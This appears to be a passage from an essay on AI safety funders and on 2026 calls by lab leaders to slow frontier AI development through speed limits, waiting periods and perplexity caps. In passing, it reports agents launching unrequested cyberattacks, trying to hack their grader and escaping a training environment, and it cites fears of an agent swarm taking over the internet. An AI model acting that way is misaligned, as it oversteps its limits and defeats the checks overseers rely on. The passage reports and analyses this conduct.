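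The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes several newer funders that emphasise speed. AISTOF, founded in 2023, looks for gaps that need filling quickly. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, uses a simplified version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application process and plans four rounds of grants a year. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, started giving fast grants in 2026. Quick grants make sense for anyone who thinks little time remains, but they also help small funders find projects that larger ones are too slow to support. These three expect to give about $34 million between them in 2026, less than 2 per cent of the total.

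Tallinn's aims seem to have changed more. Alongside research, he now wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, off-switches and certification for data centres. These measures could give researchers more time.

### The calls to slow down

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is more people than McAleese had counted in the whole safety field a year earlier, though signing a letter takes far less commitment than changing jobs. The signatories asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the letter, they wanted to lay the groundwork for a later slowdown without calling for an immediate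 one.

Amodei did call for a slowdown, in an essay that Berkowitz (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. One of the two reasons he gives is speed. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

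His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. This short timeline is for a dangerous ability rather than for a seed AI. Amodei therefore gives timelines as a reason, but his essay doesn't show that a changed forecast would have been enough without the incident.

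OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies much less on dates. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two arguments for this: that people should keep control of their future, and that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. After one of its agents escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, which it says cost it ground against its competitors. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obey it.

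The proposed measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki bases his case for slowing down on the state of safety research. In early September he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

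Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are uncertain about alignment. He does not base this argument on an arrival date either.

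Kaplan also points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn much of their skill at coding and science later, through reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

#### How long a delay would help

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He writes that "everything is happening faster" and asks for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

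As a voluntary first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to cost it much.

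In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a dangerous level of ability is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while the waits Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months. Either figure could overstate the actual delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

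The AI Futures Project also wants much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. A difference in dates explains little of the dispute, since both think that AI is already speeding up AI research.
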